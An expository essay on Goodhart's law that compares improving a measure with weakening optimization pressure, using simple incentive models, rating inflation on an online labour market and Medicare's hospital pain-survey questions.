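# Weaker Optimization or a Better Measure: Two Remedies for Goodhart Effects

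## Two remedies for a measure that fails under pressure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a score becomes a worse guide to what it stands for once people pursue the score itself. The idea began in monetary economics, and researchers have since applied it to exam results, crime statistics, hospital payments and the training of AI systems. The measure, or proxy, is the number someone observes and rewards, and it approximates the true value, which is what that person wants. Optimization pressure is how strongly money, rank, selection or training pushes behaviour toward a higher score. A Goodhart effect is the weakening, and sometimes the reversal, of the link between measure and true value under that pressure.

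Suppose a call centre asks each customer to rate its service from one to five. While the manager only reads the ratings, staff who solve problems get higher marks on average, though customers' moods and faults that nobody on the phone can fix add a lot of noise. Then the manager ties a bonus to the average rating. Staff keep solving problems, probably a little more diligently. They also learn to steer only happy callers to the survey, to mention that any rating below five costs staff money, and to hand out refunds the company would rather not pay. The average rises, and the manager can no longer tell how much of the rise reflects better service.

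She could improve the measure by changing what the survey asks, whom it reaches or how it records answers, so that the rating follows good service more closely. Or she could lower the pressure by keeping the survey as it is but giving its results less weight in decisions. Both have drawbacks, and it isn't obvious which she should try first.

### Where the law comes from

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, joined the Bank of England in 1968. Economists were then arguing over whether the demand for money could be predicted from incomes and interest rates, and the Bank asked him to test this for the United Kingdom. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship was fairly stable, both for M1, a narrow definition of money, and for £M3, a broad one that includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge. It also used the finding as one argument for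 ending direct controls on bank lending in 1971, since adjusting interest rates would be enough if the demand for money was stable.

Within a couple of years the relationship for £M3 had broken down. Lending and broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could account for. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the change of rules. Once free to compete, banks bid up the interest on large deposits so far that some borrowers could arguably profit by putting a loan straight back into a bank. The relationship for M1 held up. Goodhart also noticed that money-demand equations performed poorly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst breakdown almost always occurred in whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. He turned this into a joking footnote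 for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, saying that a regularity collapses when a government tries to use it for control.

This pattern comes from a handful of countries in one turbulent period, so it is only suggestive. Central banks may have preferred the broad aggregates, which were also the most exposed to competition for deposits. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, clarifies that the law concerns regularities that were real, not statistical flukes, but that depended on the institutions in force while the data accumulated.

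Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, separately reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented at a conference in Hungary in 1974. He claimed that the more weight social decisions put on a quantitative indicator, the more people corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. The sentence most people now quote comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's comment on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes students less and less as everyone comes to expect one. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, credits a nearly identical wording to Keith Hoskin, who wrote on accountability.

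Strathern's version is milder than Campbell's. A degree class that no longer distinguishes between students is less informative, but this need not harm anyone. Campbell described damage to the process being measured, such as when a school neglects whatever the test leaves out or a police force stops recording crimes. This difference affects the choice of remedy, because lowering the pressure can help a lot when people can game a measure but does little when the measure is merely noisy.

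### What each remedy looks like

Improving the measure can be as simple as rewording a question. The call centre could ask customers whether they had to ring again about the same problem instead of how satisfied they feel. It could also change the scale so that customers no longer give a five out of politeness, or survey callers at random instead of letting staff choose them. Manheim treats metric design as two separate problems, finding a number closer to the goal and stopping people from gaming it, and a change that solves one may not solve the other. Adding more measures often brings the metric closer to the goal, but it doesn't prevent gaming if people can exploit all the measures in the same way. For example, testing pupils in more subjects doesn't stop them from cheating on tests.

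A manager can lower the pressure in three common ways. The first is to keep the score for formative use, meaning feedback with no reward or penalty attached. Summative use, by contrast, means judging, paying, ranking or promoting by the score. Manheim's example is a firm that stops awarding year-end bonuses on its performance data and instead uses the data to find out who is excelling and who is falling behind, so the strong can mentor the weak. The second is a weight cap, which limits the share of the bonus the rating may decide. The third is to stop early, paying a bonus to everyone whose average reaches 4.2 and nothing extra for higher averages. Manheim lists this under "limiting maximization" and suggests that sales staff who need only hit a target have less reason to steal credit from colleagues or badger customers.

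He acknowledges that these can go wrong. After regulators capped the duty hours of airline crews, airlines began logging the hours and scheduling crews up to the cap, so crews may now be more tired than before anyone measured. Some tradable emissions credit schemes set targets that were too easy, and nobody had a reason to go further once they had met them. The formative option works only if somebody keeps it formative. England's phonics check for six-year-olds began as a way to find children at risk of reading difficulties, but it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. In each case, the restraint depended on how people used the number, and they changed how they used it.

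### Choosing the best of many candidates

A calculation shows when the benefits of weaker optimization outweigh its drawbacks. Suppose an employer tests n applicants and hires the one with the highest score. Each applicant has a true value V, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The test adds an independent, normally distributed error E with mean 0 and variance s², and the employer sees only V + E. AI developers use the same procedure, called best-of-n. A model writes n answers, a reward model (a second model trained on human judgements to score outputs) rates them, and the developer keeps the top one. In both cases, n is the optimization pressure.

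The largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution has an expected value m(n), which is 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100. Scores have a standard deviation of √(1+s²), so the winning score averages m(n)·√(1+s²). On average, a share 1/(1+s²) of any score above the mean is true value, and the rest is luck. Multiplying the average winning score by this share gives the winner's expected true value, m(n)/√(1+s²).

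| Error variance s² | Candidates n | Expected winning score | Expected true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |

With an error variance of 1, half of the winning score is luck on average. Testing a hundred applicants instead of ten widens the expected gap between the winner's score and true value from 1.09 to 1.77, so an employer who took scores at face value would be more disappointed by the winner of the larger field. She would still make a better hire on average, because the winner's expected value never falls as the number of applicants grows. Cutting the field from 100 to 10 loses 0.68 of true value and saves only the cost of testing. With ten applicants, improving the test so that its error variance falls from 1 to 0.25 raises the winner's expected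 value about as much as giving the original test to 24 applicants.

Manheim illustrates the same effect with height and basketball. Taller people tend to be better players, but the best players among the tallest people are unlikely to be the very tallest. A coach who knew nothing else would still do well to pick tall people. An earlier version of the argument, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018), proposes replacing height with a weighted sum of height, athleticism, skill and experience. Manheim calls this a partial improvement to the measure because it works only as far as the designer understands what causes good play.

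### When people can game the score

Unlike the applicants, the call-centre staff responded to the measure, which changes the answer. Suppose a worker puts in real effort e and gaming g. Her score is e + a·g, where a is how much a unit of gaming raises the score. Her pay is w times the score, where w is the weight the employer gives the measure. Effort burdens her by e²/2 and gaming by g²/2, in units of pay. She increases each until a little more would add as much burden as pay, which gives e = w and g = a·w. Doubling the weight therefore doubles both real effort and gaming.

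Real effort is worth 1 per unit to the employer, and gaming does harm h per unit. The value left after the costs of exertion is

w(1 − h·a) − w²(1 + a²)/2,

and the weight that maximizes it is (1 − h·a)/(1 + a²). If h·a is 1 or more, the best weight is zero: every bit of reward attached to the score does more damage than good, and the employer should pay a flat wage.

If h = 0.5 and there is no gaming, the employer would set w = 1 and get a value of 0.5. With an easily gamed score (a = 1), the same weight gives a value of −0.5. The best weight is then 0.25, which gives 0.06, barely more than a flat wage. If a better measure lowers a to 0.2, the best weight rises to 0.87 and the value to 0.39. An employer who improved the measure but kept the weight at 0.25 would get 0.19, about half the value available.

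Accuracy and pressure are therefore complements, meaning that more of one raises the return on the other, so the two remedies belong in one decision. The cap that suits a bad measure is too tight for a good one, and even the good one deserves slightly less than full weight because some gaming remains. The example makes better measurement look more attractive than it usually is, because it treats the fall in a as free and permanent. A real employer pays for random sampling and audits, and staff keep looking for new tricks. Lowering the weight costs almost nothing and works even against tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

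The reasoning comes from the economics of incentives. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks, some hard to measure. A strong reward for the measurable task draws effort away from the others, so the best contract may put a weak incentive on that task, or none, even if the employer can measure it perfectly. George Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, analysed incentives using the angle between what raises the score and what raises the true value. In the example above, that angle is about 72 degrees when a = 1 and about 38 degrees when a = 0.2. The most value that any weight can extract depends only on the angle. An employer can reach that maximum by tuning the weight, but needs a better measure to raise it.

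Weisbrod (2025), in *Why Strong Rewards in Government and Nonprofit Programs Don't Work*, applies this line of thought to public services, where (he argues) important outputs are more often costly to measure than in private firms. Rewarding what is easy to count and ignoring the rest is, in his view, neither efficient nor fair, and he sees an efficiency case for extremely weak rewards wherever measures are partial. His showcase is the pay of American federal judges. Congress sets it, every judge at a given level of court gets the same amount, performance plays no part, and the system has worked this way since 1789. I[t]

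## An online labour market that tried both remedies

An online labour market, where people hire one another for a few hours' work, needs to score workers, whereas Congress can pay federal judges without scoring them. An employer has usually never met the programmer or translator applying to work for her, and ratings from earlier employers are often all she has to go on. Those ratings help her only if she acts on them, so a worker with poor ratings loses money.

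*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studies a large online labour market, using data from most of its history. When a contract ends, the employer scores the worker from one to five on six criteria, such as skills, quality of work and communication. The platform combines the six scores into one and shows the worker's average on a public profile. Workers also rate employers, and the platform already prevents the most obvious source of distortion, retaliation for a bad rating, by revealing both ratings at the same time.

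The ratings inflated anyway, with the average rising from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. Nearly half of that increase came in 2007. The share of contracts with a perfect five rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in all four of the other marketplaces from which Filippas and colleagues obtained data, including a rival labour market and a home-sharing platform.

### Better work or lower standards?

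Ratings may have risen because workers improved, the worst workers left, or the platform got better at matching people to jobs, rather than because employers lowered their standards. To separate these explanations, Filippas and colleagues used the comments that employers write alongside the stars as a check. Employers have less reason to exaggerate in comments, because the platform doesn't average them or show them prominently to employers comparing candidates, and workers can complain about a missing star more easily than about a lukewarm sentence.

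They trained a model to predict star ratings from comments, using the earliest quarter of the data, and then applied it to all the later comments. Its predictions estimate the ratings that employers with the original standards would have given alongside the same comments. Over the whole period the actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, while the predicted average reached only 4.25. Warmer comments therefore account for 0.29 of the 0.90 rise, and the other 0.61, or 67.7%, is their estimate of inflation. When they trained the model on a larger set of comments from the middle of the period, the estimate fell to 56.6%. From these two results they conclude that more than half of the rise came from lower standards. They describe it as a six-year rise, although their graphs run from 2007 to 2016.

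The estimate of how much of the increase was due to inflation changed between versions of the study. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) put the share at a minimum of 35–45%. The abstract of the journal version, published in *Marketing Science* in 2022 and reprinted by Lewis (2022) in *In Demand*, attributes "much of" the increase to inflation and gives no percentage.

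Filippas and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because employers may have begun to exaggerate in comments too. But there is also a bias in the other direction. A short comment is a rough guide to how satisfied someone was, and when the words are vague, the predictions of a model trained when the average was 3.96 will tend to be close to that average. If the work improved, the predictions would lag behind. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but it would be hard to explain the whole gap this way, since employers who wrote that the work was "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

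The inflation also made the ratings less useful. For each quarter, Filippas and colleagues calculated the share of variation in ratings that was not explained by which worker received them. This share, which they treat as noise, grew from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016. The calculation assumes that the spread of workers' abilities stayed the same, which nobody can check directly. If the assumption holds, this is a Goodhart effect of the kind Strathern described, in which a measure gets worse at distinguishing between individuals. A platform could correct for a general rise by subtracting a constant from every score, but it can't recover differences between workers who all have a five.

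### Ratings without consequences

In April 2013 the platform began asking employers for an additional, private rating. They were asked whether they would hire the same person again for a similar project, with four answers from "definitely yes" to "definitely not". The platform told them that it wanted the answer only for internal evaluation and that neither the worker nor future employers would see it. This left almost no pressure on the new rating, while the public one carried on as before.

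About 15% of employers privately chose one of the two negative answers, but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not rehire a worker, 28.4% gave that worker four or more stars on the public profile. Hardly any employers praised a worker privately while criticising them publicly.

In June 2014 the platform replaced the question with a scale from 0 to 10, on which employers rated how likely they were to recommend the worker to a friend or colleague. Over the next nine months the average private score fell while the average public score for the same contracts rose. By the end the two had moved 3.5 percentage points apart, relative to their starting levels. If employers had become happier, both scores should have risen.

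This is good evidence that the public ratings overstated satisfaction, but weaker evidence about why, because the two ratings differed in more than their consequences. For one, employers scored the worker on six qualities, and for the other, they said whether they would want to hire the worker again. An employer can honestly give a polite, punctual translator four stars and still prefer to hire someone else next time. The platform later isolated the effect of the consequences by changing them while keeping the question the same.

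### Why an employer hides a bad experience

In the previous section's gaming example, a worker manipulated the score that her pay depended on. Here the person giving the score distorts it, although she earns nothing by doing so. Filippas and colleagues explain this by modelling how she chooses what score to give.

Workers are of either high or low quality. A worker of quality q does a good job with probability q, and a good job is worth 1 to the employer while a bad one is worth nothing. The employer then leaves either a good or a bad rating. The next employer sees the rating, infers how likely the worker is to be of high quality, and pays what she expects the work to be worth. A worker with a bad rating therefore earns Δw less than one with a good rating.

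After a good job the employer always leaves a good rating. After a bad job she has to choose. Telling the truth gives her some benefit b, such as the satisfaction of being honest or of warning others. But it costs the worker Δw, and a share c of that loss falls back on her, because she feels guilty, or the worker complains or refuses to work for her again. Employers differ in c. An employer misreports when the benefit of the truth is no greater than the part of the worker's loss that she bears:

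b ≤ c·Δw.

The size of Δw depends on how honest everyone else is. Suppose a share p of employers would report a bad job truthfully. Then

Δw(p) = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − p·k²),

where θ is the share of high-quality workers, q_H and q_L are the two quality levels, and k is the chance that a randomly chosen worker does a bad job. The market settles at the p for which exactly a share p of employers have a c low enough to stay honest.

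For example, suppose half the workers are high quality, with q_H = 0.8 and q_L = 0.2, so k = 0.5. Let b be 0.09 and let c be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across employers. If everyone is honest, Δw is 0.36, and only employers with c below 0.25 find honesty worthwhile. The other three-quarters will hide their next bad experience, so universal honesty can't last. The market settles when 40% of employers are honest.

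| | All employers honest | Market settled (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs done well | 50% | 50% |
| Jobs with a good rating | 50% | 80% |
| High-quality workers among those rated good | 80% | 57.5% |
| Pay after a good rating | 0.68 | 0.545 |
| Pay after a bad rating | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Difference in pay, Δw | 0.36 | 0.225 |

Good ratings have gone from half of all jobs to four-fifths although the work is no better, so a good rating is now weak evidence of quality. The change takes time because employers face the choice only when a job goes badly. In this example, the honest share falls from 100% to 62.5% after one round, and later falls are smaller. Filippas and colleagues point out that the real averages also rose fast at first and then flattened.

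In their verbal explanation, Filippas and colleagues argue that inflation feeds on itself, because once high ratings are normal, a mediocre one looks worse and hurts the worker more. In their basic model, however, the penalty Δw shrinks as employers become less honest, because a good rating no longer means much, and the shrinking penalty stops the inflation. They get closer to their verbal account in an appendix, where they add disastrous jobs that employers always report truthfully. As milder complaints disappear, a bad rating becomes a sign of disaster, and pay after a bad rating falls.

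The model also fits the difference between ratings of products and ratings of people. Reviewers of films or household products have no individual to hurt, so c is close to zero. Ratings on such sites have lower averages and a wider spread, and they sometimes decline over time. By contrast, Filippas and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 received five stars.

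### Putting the private score on display

If nobody sees a rating, it can't lower the worker's pay, so Δw is zero and any employer who even slightly prefers honesty tells the truth. This fits the candour of the private ratings. But because nobody saw those ratings, they gave employers no help in choosing whom to hire.

In March 2015 the platform announced that it would combine the private ratings into a new score and show it on workers' profiles. It updated this score only after every five new ratings, so that workers couldn't tell which employer had given them a low rating. If employers inflated ratings only because they feared an angry worker, they would be expected to stay candid under this system. In the model's terms, Δw had gone up, but the platform hoped that anonymity would keep c near zero.

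Private ratings began to rise immediately. To check whether satisfaction had risen too, Filippas and colleagues again used written comments, this time to predict the private rating. Before the change, the actual and predicted ratings were close. Afterwards the actual ratings rose while the predictions stayed roughly the same, and the gap grew by 0.13 points on average, on a scale that runs to ten. In their preferred analysis, which compares each employer with her own earlier behaviour and allows for a trend, the ratings jumped by 0.067 points and then rose by another 0.011 each month.

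In *Reputation Inflation*, an earlier version of the same paper, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) projected that if ratings kept rising at the same rate, the average would reach the top of the scale about seven years after the change. They left this projection out of the 2020 version. It is better read as an indication of direction than a forecast, because it extends a straight line far beyond roughly fifteen months of data, and their model predicts that inflation slows as a market settles.

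The episode supports the idea that stakes cause inflation, because the question and the scale stayed the same while the consequences changed. But the platform switched everyone at once, so no group of employers kept their ratings private, and the comments have to serve as the comparison. The effect was also small, about 8% of a standard deviation of the gap between actual and predicted ratings. Anonymity didn't prevent the inflation. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers don't want to harm workers even when the workers can't find out who did it, but they concede that workers may have begun to tell employers how much the private score now mattered. In an earlier survey by the platform, 20% of employers had felt pressure to leave a more positive public rating.

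As with England's phonics check, people attached consequences to the harmless score about as soon as it proved useful. This was sensible for the platform, because a marketplace gains little from candid scores that it never shows to anyone. Filippas and colleagues see a basic tension between making ratings matter and keeping them informative.

Even before the change, while stakes were still low, private scores averaged above 9 on the 0–10 scale. Many employers apparently give high scores out of habit, regardless of how the scores are used, so lowering the pressure does little to change their ratings.

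### Rewriting the question

Garg and Johari (2019), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, tested whether a better question would help. For 90 days in 2018, an online labour market added one more question to its feedback form and randomly varied the wording. (Neither paper names its marketplace, so the two may or may not be the same.) Of the six versions, one asked for a number and five offered answers in words. Among those five, one compared the freelancer with what the client had expected, one used a series of adjectives, and three compared the freelancer with the average. Those last three were a plain question, the same question with the answers in shuffled order, and the same question with a note that the answer would not affect the freelancer's score.

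On the numeric scale, 80.6% of clients chose the top rating, compared with at most 35.8% on any verbal scale. Clients received a scale at random, so differences in freelancer quality can't explain the gap. Garg and Johari's explanation is that words fix what each level means. A client who gives five out of five may mean only that nothing went wrong, since a five has come to mean that. To pick the top answer on a verbal scale, she has to make a definite claim about the freelancer, which fewer clients are willing to do.

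A wider spread of ratings isn't necessarily more accurate, because clients could have answered at random. Garg and Johari checked whether the answers were linked to real preferences, including whether clients hired the same freelancer again, and judged the verbal scales much more informative about quality. Their paper appeared in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management* in 2021.

Rewording the question more than halved the share of top ratings at once, whereas the 2015 change, which added public consequences, moved the private score by only about a tenth of a point. The two results measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that wording strongly affects where ratings start and that higher stakes raise them slowly.

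Clients who saw the note, which told them that their answer couldn't harm the freelancer, were no harsher than clients who didn't. The average was 3.78 with the note and 3.76 without it, on a scale from 0 to 5, and a difference that small could easily be chance. This is weak evidence about whether clients hold back to avoid harming freelancers, because the question was new and carried no real stakes in any of the six versions. Clients without the note had little reason to expect harm either, so the note may have told them something they already assumed. Garg and Johari acknowledge that they did not test the questions under real stakes and that some inflation is to be expected.

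### How long would a better scale last?

There is an early sign of that inflation within the trial, even though the new question was harmless and only weeks old. Clients' scores on it rose by between 0.8 and 1.4 points per hundred ratings they gave. If this continued in a straight line, a client who began at the average of 3.76 would be giving everyone the maximum after 90 to 155 ratings. Few clients ever rate that many freelancers, and some of the rise may reflect real improvement, since people who hire often learn whom to hire.

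The history of the original five-star scale is another reason for caution. At the start of 2007, 33% of contracts received its top rating, close to the share for the verbal scales in 2018. A 90-day test in 2007 would have shown ratings that were well spread and apparently informative. The scale deteriorated only after its ratings had carried consequences for years. Verbal scales are harder to inflate, because an employer has to stretch the meaning of a sentence further than the meaning of a number. But employers can still do it, as those who gave 2.4 stars to "terrible" work show. A trial could settle whether verbal ratings stay informative by showing them on the profiles of randomly chosen workers and following those workers for several years.

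When a platform changes its rating scale, workers' old and new ratings no longer mean the same thing, so it has to discard part of everyone's history or combine figures that don't match. Even small changes to a form affect the answers. According to IESE Business School's *Starry right?* (2021), people give a product a different overall rating depending on whether the site also asks about particular features, and which ones. Repeatedly improving the measure as each version becomes less informative would make comparisons over time even harder.

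Other platforms have tried to protect the rater instead. Filippas and colleagues cite research on eBay, where ratings became more informative and buyers more satisfied after the company stopped sellers from answering a bad rating with a negative one. Airbnb had much less success when it began to reveal hosts' and guests' reviews at the same time, which lowered the share of five-star ratings by only 1.2%. The difference makes sense if fear of retaliation is one part of c and reluctance to hurt someone is another. A platform can remove the fear by changing its rules, but an employer who knows that a bad rating may keep a stranger from getting their next job will feel reluctant under any rules.

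In the United States Army, a senior officer can't be generous to everyone, because he may give the "most qualified" mark to no more than half of the officers he rates. Filippas and colleagues doubt that a marketplace could easily impose such a limit, because its ratings arrive one at a time from employers who may hire only once or twice.

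## Pain questions and payment weights in Medicare's hospital survey

Patients who fill in Medicare's hospital survey rate a whole institution, unlike clients on a freelance marketplace, who know whose income their ratings affect. Medicare, the American government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, uses a published formula to adjust hospitals' payments based on the answers. Anyone can therefore work out what a hospital stood to gain or lose from a single topic on the survey.

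The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, launched the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS) survey in October 2006. Hospitals contact a random sample of adult patients, starting between 48 hours and six weeks after discharge, and most questions ask how often something happened, from "never" to "always". CMS then raised the stakes for hospitals in three steps (CMS, 2024). From July 2007, hospitals had to collect and submit the answers to receive their full annual payment increase. CMS began publishing the scores in March 2008, and from October 2012 it used them to set part of what it pays hospitals, through its Hospital Value-Based Purchasing programme.

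### What one topic was worth

Under this programme CMS holds back a small share of the basic fee it pays for each admission, then returns the money to hospitals according to their scores. The share was 1.75% in fiscal year 2016, which began in October 2015, and rose to 2% a year later. Patient experience made up 25% of a hospital's total score, with eight survey topics, which CMS calls dimensions, counting equally. Pain management was one of them, along with communication with nurses and the cleanliness and quietness of the hospital.

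Tefera and Lehrman (2016), in *The HCAHPS Survey, Pain Management, and Opioid Misuse*, a webinar in which two CMS officials answered critics of the survey, multiplied the three shares:

1/8 × 25% × 1.75% = 0.055% of the basic fees.

For a hospital that receives $50 million a year in these fees, the whole programme put $875,000 at stake. Patient experience accounted for about $219,000 of that, including about $27,300 for pain management. If the average fee is $10,000, that is roughly $5.50 per Medicare admission for pain management.

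This sum understates the incentive a little. CMS pays out everything it withholds, so if the average hospital scores 40 points out of 100, each point earns two and a half times what the simple multiplication implies. The difference between the worst and best possible pain scores would then be worth about $68,000 to the example hospital, or 0.14% of its fees, though few hospitals could move that far. Tefera and Lehrman call the effect on overall payment negligible, and the correction doesn't much change that conclusion.

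### Pressure from inside the hospital

The pain dimension had three questions: whether patients had needed medicine for pain, how often their pain was well controlled, and how often staff did everything they could to help. None of the questions mentioned opioids, but the United States was in an opioid epidemic, and doctors complained that the easiest way to get patients to answer "always" was to prescribe more opioids.

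In the webinar's question session, one participant pointed out that patients ask for opioids by name, and that a doctor who knows the scores are public and affect payment may give in. Another, an emergency physician with more than forty years' experience, accused CMS of being at the centre of the opioid epidemic. The Society of Hospital Medicine, which represents doctors who work in hospitals, called the questions a "perverse incentive" because the "everything" that staff can do for pain includes opioids.

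A doctor seems unlikely to change a prescription over $5.50 that goes to her employer. The likelier explanation is that hospitals magnified the incentive when they passed it on to doctors. According to Becker's Hospital Review, three CMS officials, including Tefera and Lehrman, complained in the journal JAMA that many hospitals were breaking down their survey results and linking them to financial incentives for individual physicians or groups. Suppose a hospital bases 5% of a doctor's salary on patient surveys, and pain is one of five equally weighted topics. Pain scores then determine 1% of her salary, about eighteen times the share of income that the hospital has at stake on them.

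The scores are also much less accurate at that level. CMS requires at least 100 completed surveys a year before a hospital's scores count for payment, and it recommends 300. If 70% of a hospital's patients would answer "always", a sample of 300 will usually land within about 5 percentage points of that. A sample of 20, which is plausible for a single doctor, will often miss by 10 points and sometimes by 20. Patients also see many staff during a stay, so their answers may have little to do with the doctor whose bonus depends on them.

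CMS could discourage this practice but not stop it, because hospitals own their data. A weight cap in the national formula therefore limited the pressure on hospitals but not the pressure on prescribers.

### Out of the payment formula

In April 2016 the American Hospital Association (AHA 2016) urged CMS to suspend the pain questions from the payment programme while it investigated. The association still wanted CMS to ask about pain and publish the results, and it expected redesigned questions to return to the payment formula later. CMS proposed the suspension in July, and its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, conceded that the questions had only "a very limited connection" to Medicare payment.

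CMS (2016) finalized the removal on 1 November. It said it wanted to eliminate any financial pressure that clinicians "may feel" to overprescribe, but added that there was no empirical evidence of such an effect. The agency was therefore responding to reported feelings of pressure, in a case where a mistake could lead to deaths and the remedy had almost no downside.

The change applied to payments from fiscal 2018, which began in October 2017. Those payments were based on surveys of patients discharged during 2016, so hospitals learned in November 2016 that most of that year's pain answers, already collected, would not count. CMS kept collecting and publishing the scores, so the change reduced the pressure without removing it. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had told CMS that public reporting was itself a possible cause of higher opioid use. Hospitals could also still pay doctors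 based on the results.

The overall pressure on hospitals to score well on patient experience didn't fall, because the domain kept its 25% weight. A dimension on how well staff prepared patients to leave hospital entered the formula in the same year. Payments once tied to pain scores now depended on other answers to the same survey.

### Asking whether staff talked about pain

CMS had already begun working on a different measure. From January 2018, patients reported whether they had any pain, how often staff talked with them about how much pain they had, and how often staff talked with them about how to treat it. They no longer reported whether the pain went away.

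The agency had tested the new questions on patients discharged from 51 hospitals in early 2016. CMS's *Development of a New Communication About Pain Composite Measure for the HCAHPS* (2017) compares their reliability with that of the old questions. Reliability is the share of the variation in hospitals' scores that comes from lasting differences between hospitals rather than from chance in which patients answered.

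| Question | Reliability with 300 surveys |
|---|---|
| Old: how often pain was well controlled | 0.71 |
| Old: how often staff did everything they could | 0.83 |
| New: how often staff talked about how much pain | 0.88 |
| New: how often staff talked about how to treat it | 0.90 |

The new questions were better by this standard, but they were worse at tracking what patients seem to care about. When CMS used all the pain questions together to predict patients' overall rating of the hospital, the two old questions were most strongly linked to it, and the two new ones came third and fourth. Hospitals' scores on the new questions were only moderately correlated with their scores for pain control, at 0.51 and 0.62.

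The U.S. Pain Foundation, a patient group, objected that regulators were now telling staff that talking to patients about pain mattered more than treating it. The objection is fair, because a nurse can raise a score for conversation by asking every patient about pain on every round, even if nobody acts on the answers. That probably made the new measure easier to game than the old one.

Gaming the new questions, however, does much less damage. In the call-centre example, the best weight for the easily gamed score was 0.25, which gained the employer only 0.06. If gaming becomes harmless but stays just as easy, the best weight rises to 0.5 and the gain to 0.25. By that reasoning, a question that leads staff to have pointless conversations can deserve a place in a payment formula where one that leads them to prescribe unnecessary opioids does not. CMS never put the new questions into the formula,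 so this was not tested.

### Dropped altogether

The replacement questions lasted 21 months. In 2018, following advice from a White House commission on the opioid crisis, CMS proposed to drop them too, starting with patients discharged in January 2022. Under that original plan, as summarised by the Beryl Institute (2023), a patient experience organisation, CMS would have published the scores from October 2020 in the meantime.

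Congress moved faster with the SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act, an opioid law signed in October 2018. The Act barred CMS from publishing the answers collected in 2018 and 2019 (HFMA 2018). For surveys from 2020 onwards, section 6104 allowed questions on how staff communicated about pain only if they took account of whether staff had told patients about the risks of opioids and about other treatments.

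CMS had tested such a question in its 2016 trial, asking whether staff explained the side effects of pain medicine before giving it. The agency left it out because it fitted poorly with the other two questions and had lower reliability (0.79). That was a sound statistical reason, but the resulting measure did not cover the harm that everyone was worried about.

In November 2018 CMS moved up the removal of the pain questions to start with patients discharged in October 2019, which cut the survey to 29 questions. CMS said it did this to comply with the Act and to avoid "any potential unintended consequences". It told a commenter who wanted faster action that an earlier date was infeasible.

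| Patients discharged | Pain questions | Counted for payment | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2015 | How well staff controlled pain | Yes, from the programme's start | Yes |
| 2016 and 2017 | How well staff controlled pain | No | Yes |
| January 2018 to September 2019 | How often staff talked about pain | No | No |
| From October 2019 | None | No | No |

For a short while the scores were used only for feedback to hospitals. According to NRC Health's *CAHPS Insider November 2019* (2019), a newsletter from a survey firm, hospitals could still compare their own pain communication scores with state and national averages in private reports until July 2020. When those reports ended, so did the national check on whether hospital patients felt that staff took their pain seriously. Tefera and Lehrman reported that 73% of patients had needed medicine for pain during their stay.

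### Did the questions raise prescribing?

CMS's main defence was that the epidemic began before the survey. Opioid prescriptions rose every year through the 1990s and 2000s, and overdose deaths climbed most steeply in the early 2000s, before the survey existed. Tefera and Lehrman blame misleading marketing by drug companies. The timing shows that the survey didn't start the epidemic, but not whether it made prescribing somewhat worse from 2008 onwards.

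Two studies that compared hospitals point in different directions. One, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* and summarised by AHA in June 2016, found that 15% of the Medicare patients it examined from 2011 filled a new opioid prescription within a week of leaving hospital. Hospitals with better pain scores had higher rates of this new use.

Lee and colleagues (2017, JAMA) studied surgical patients at 47 hospitals in Michigan. ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation, puts the sample at more than 31,000 patients. AJMC, a managed-care journal, reports that the researchers added up the opioids each hospital's patients obtained in the 30 days after discharge and sorted the hospitals into five groups by amount. Patients of the nine heaviest-prescribing hospitals obtained at least 30% more opioids than patients of the nine lightest. Yet the share of patients who said their pain was always well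 controlled was 69.1% in the heaviest group and 69.5% in the lightest. Adjusting for factors such as patients' other illnesses and earlier opioid use did not change the result.

The Michigan study is somewhat more convincing on the narrow question of whether prescribing more opioids raises scores, because it measures the quantity of drugs and controls for earlier use. But all its patients had the same private insurer, and with only 47 hospitals, a correlation weaker than about 0.29 would usually have gone undetected. Both studies count prescriptions that patients filled after leaving the hospital, whereas the survey questions concern pain during the stay.

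More importantly, neither study tests whether payment changed behaviour. Doctors may prescribe more opioids in the hope of a better score, even if doing so doesn't raise scores. If so, Lee and colleagues would have found the same result, and the incentive would still have done harm. CMS said it knew of no evidence that doctors prescribed opioids to improve scores, but few people had looked.

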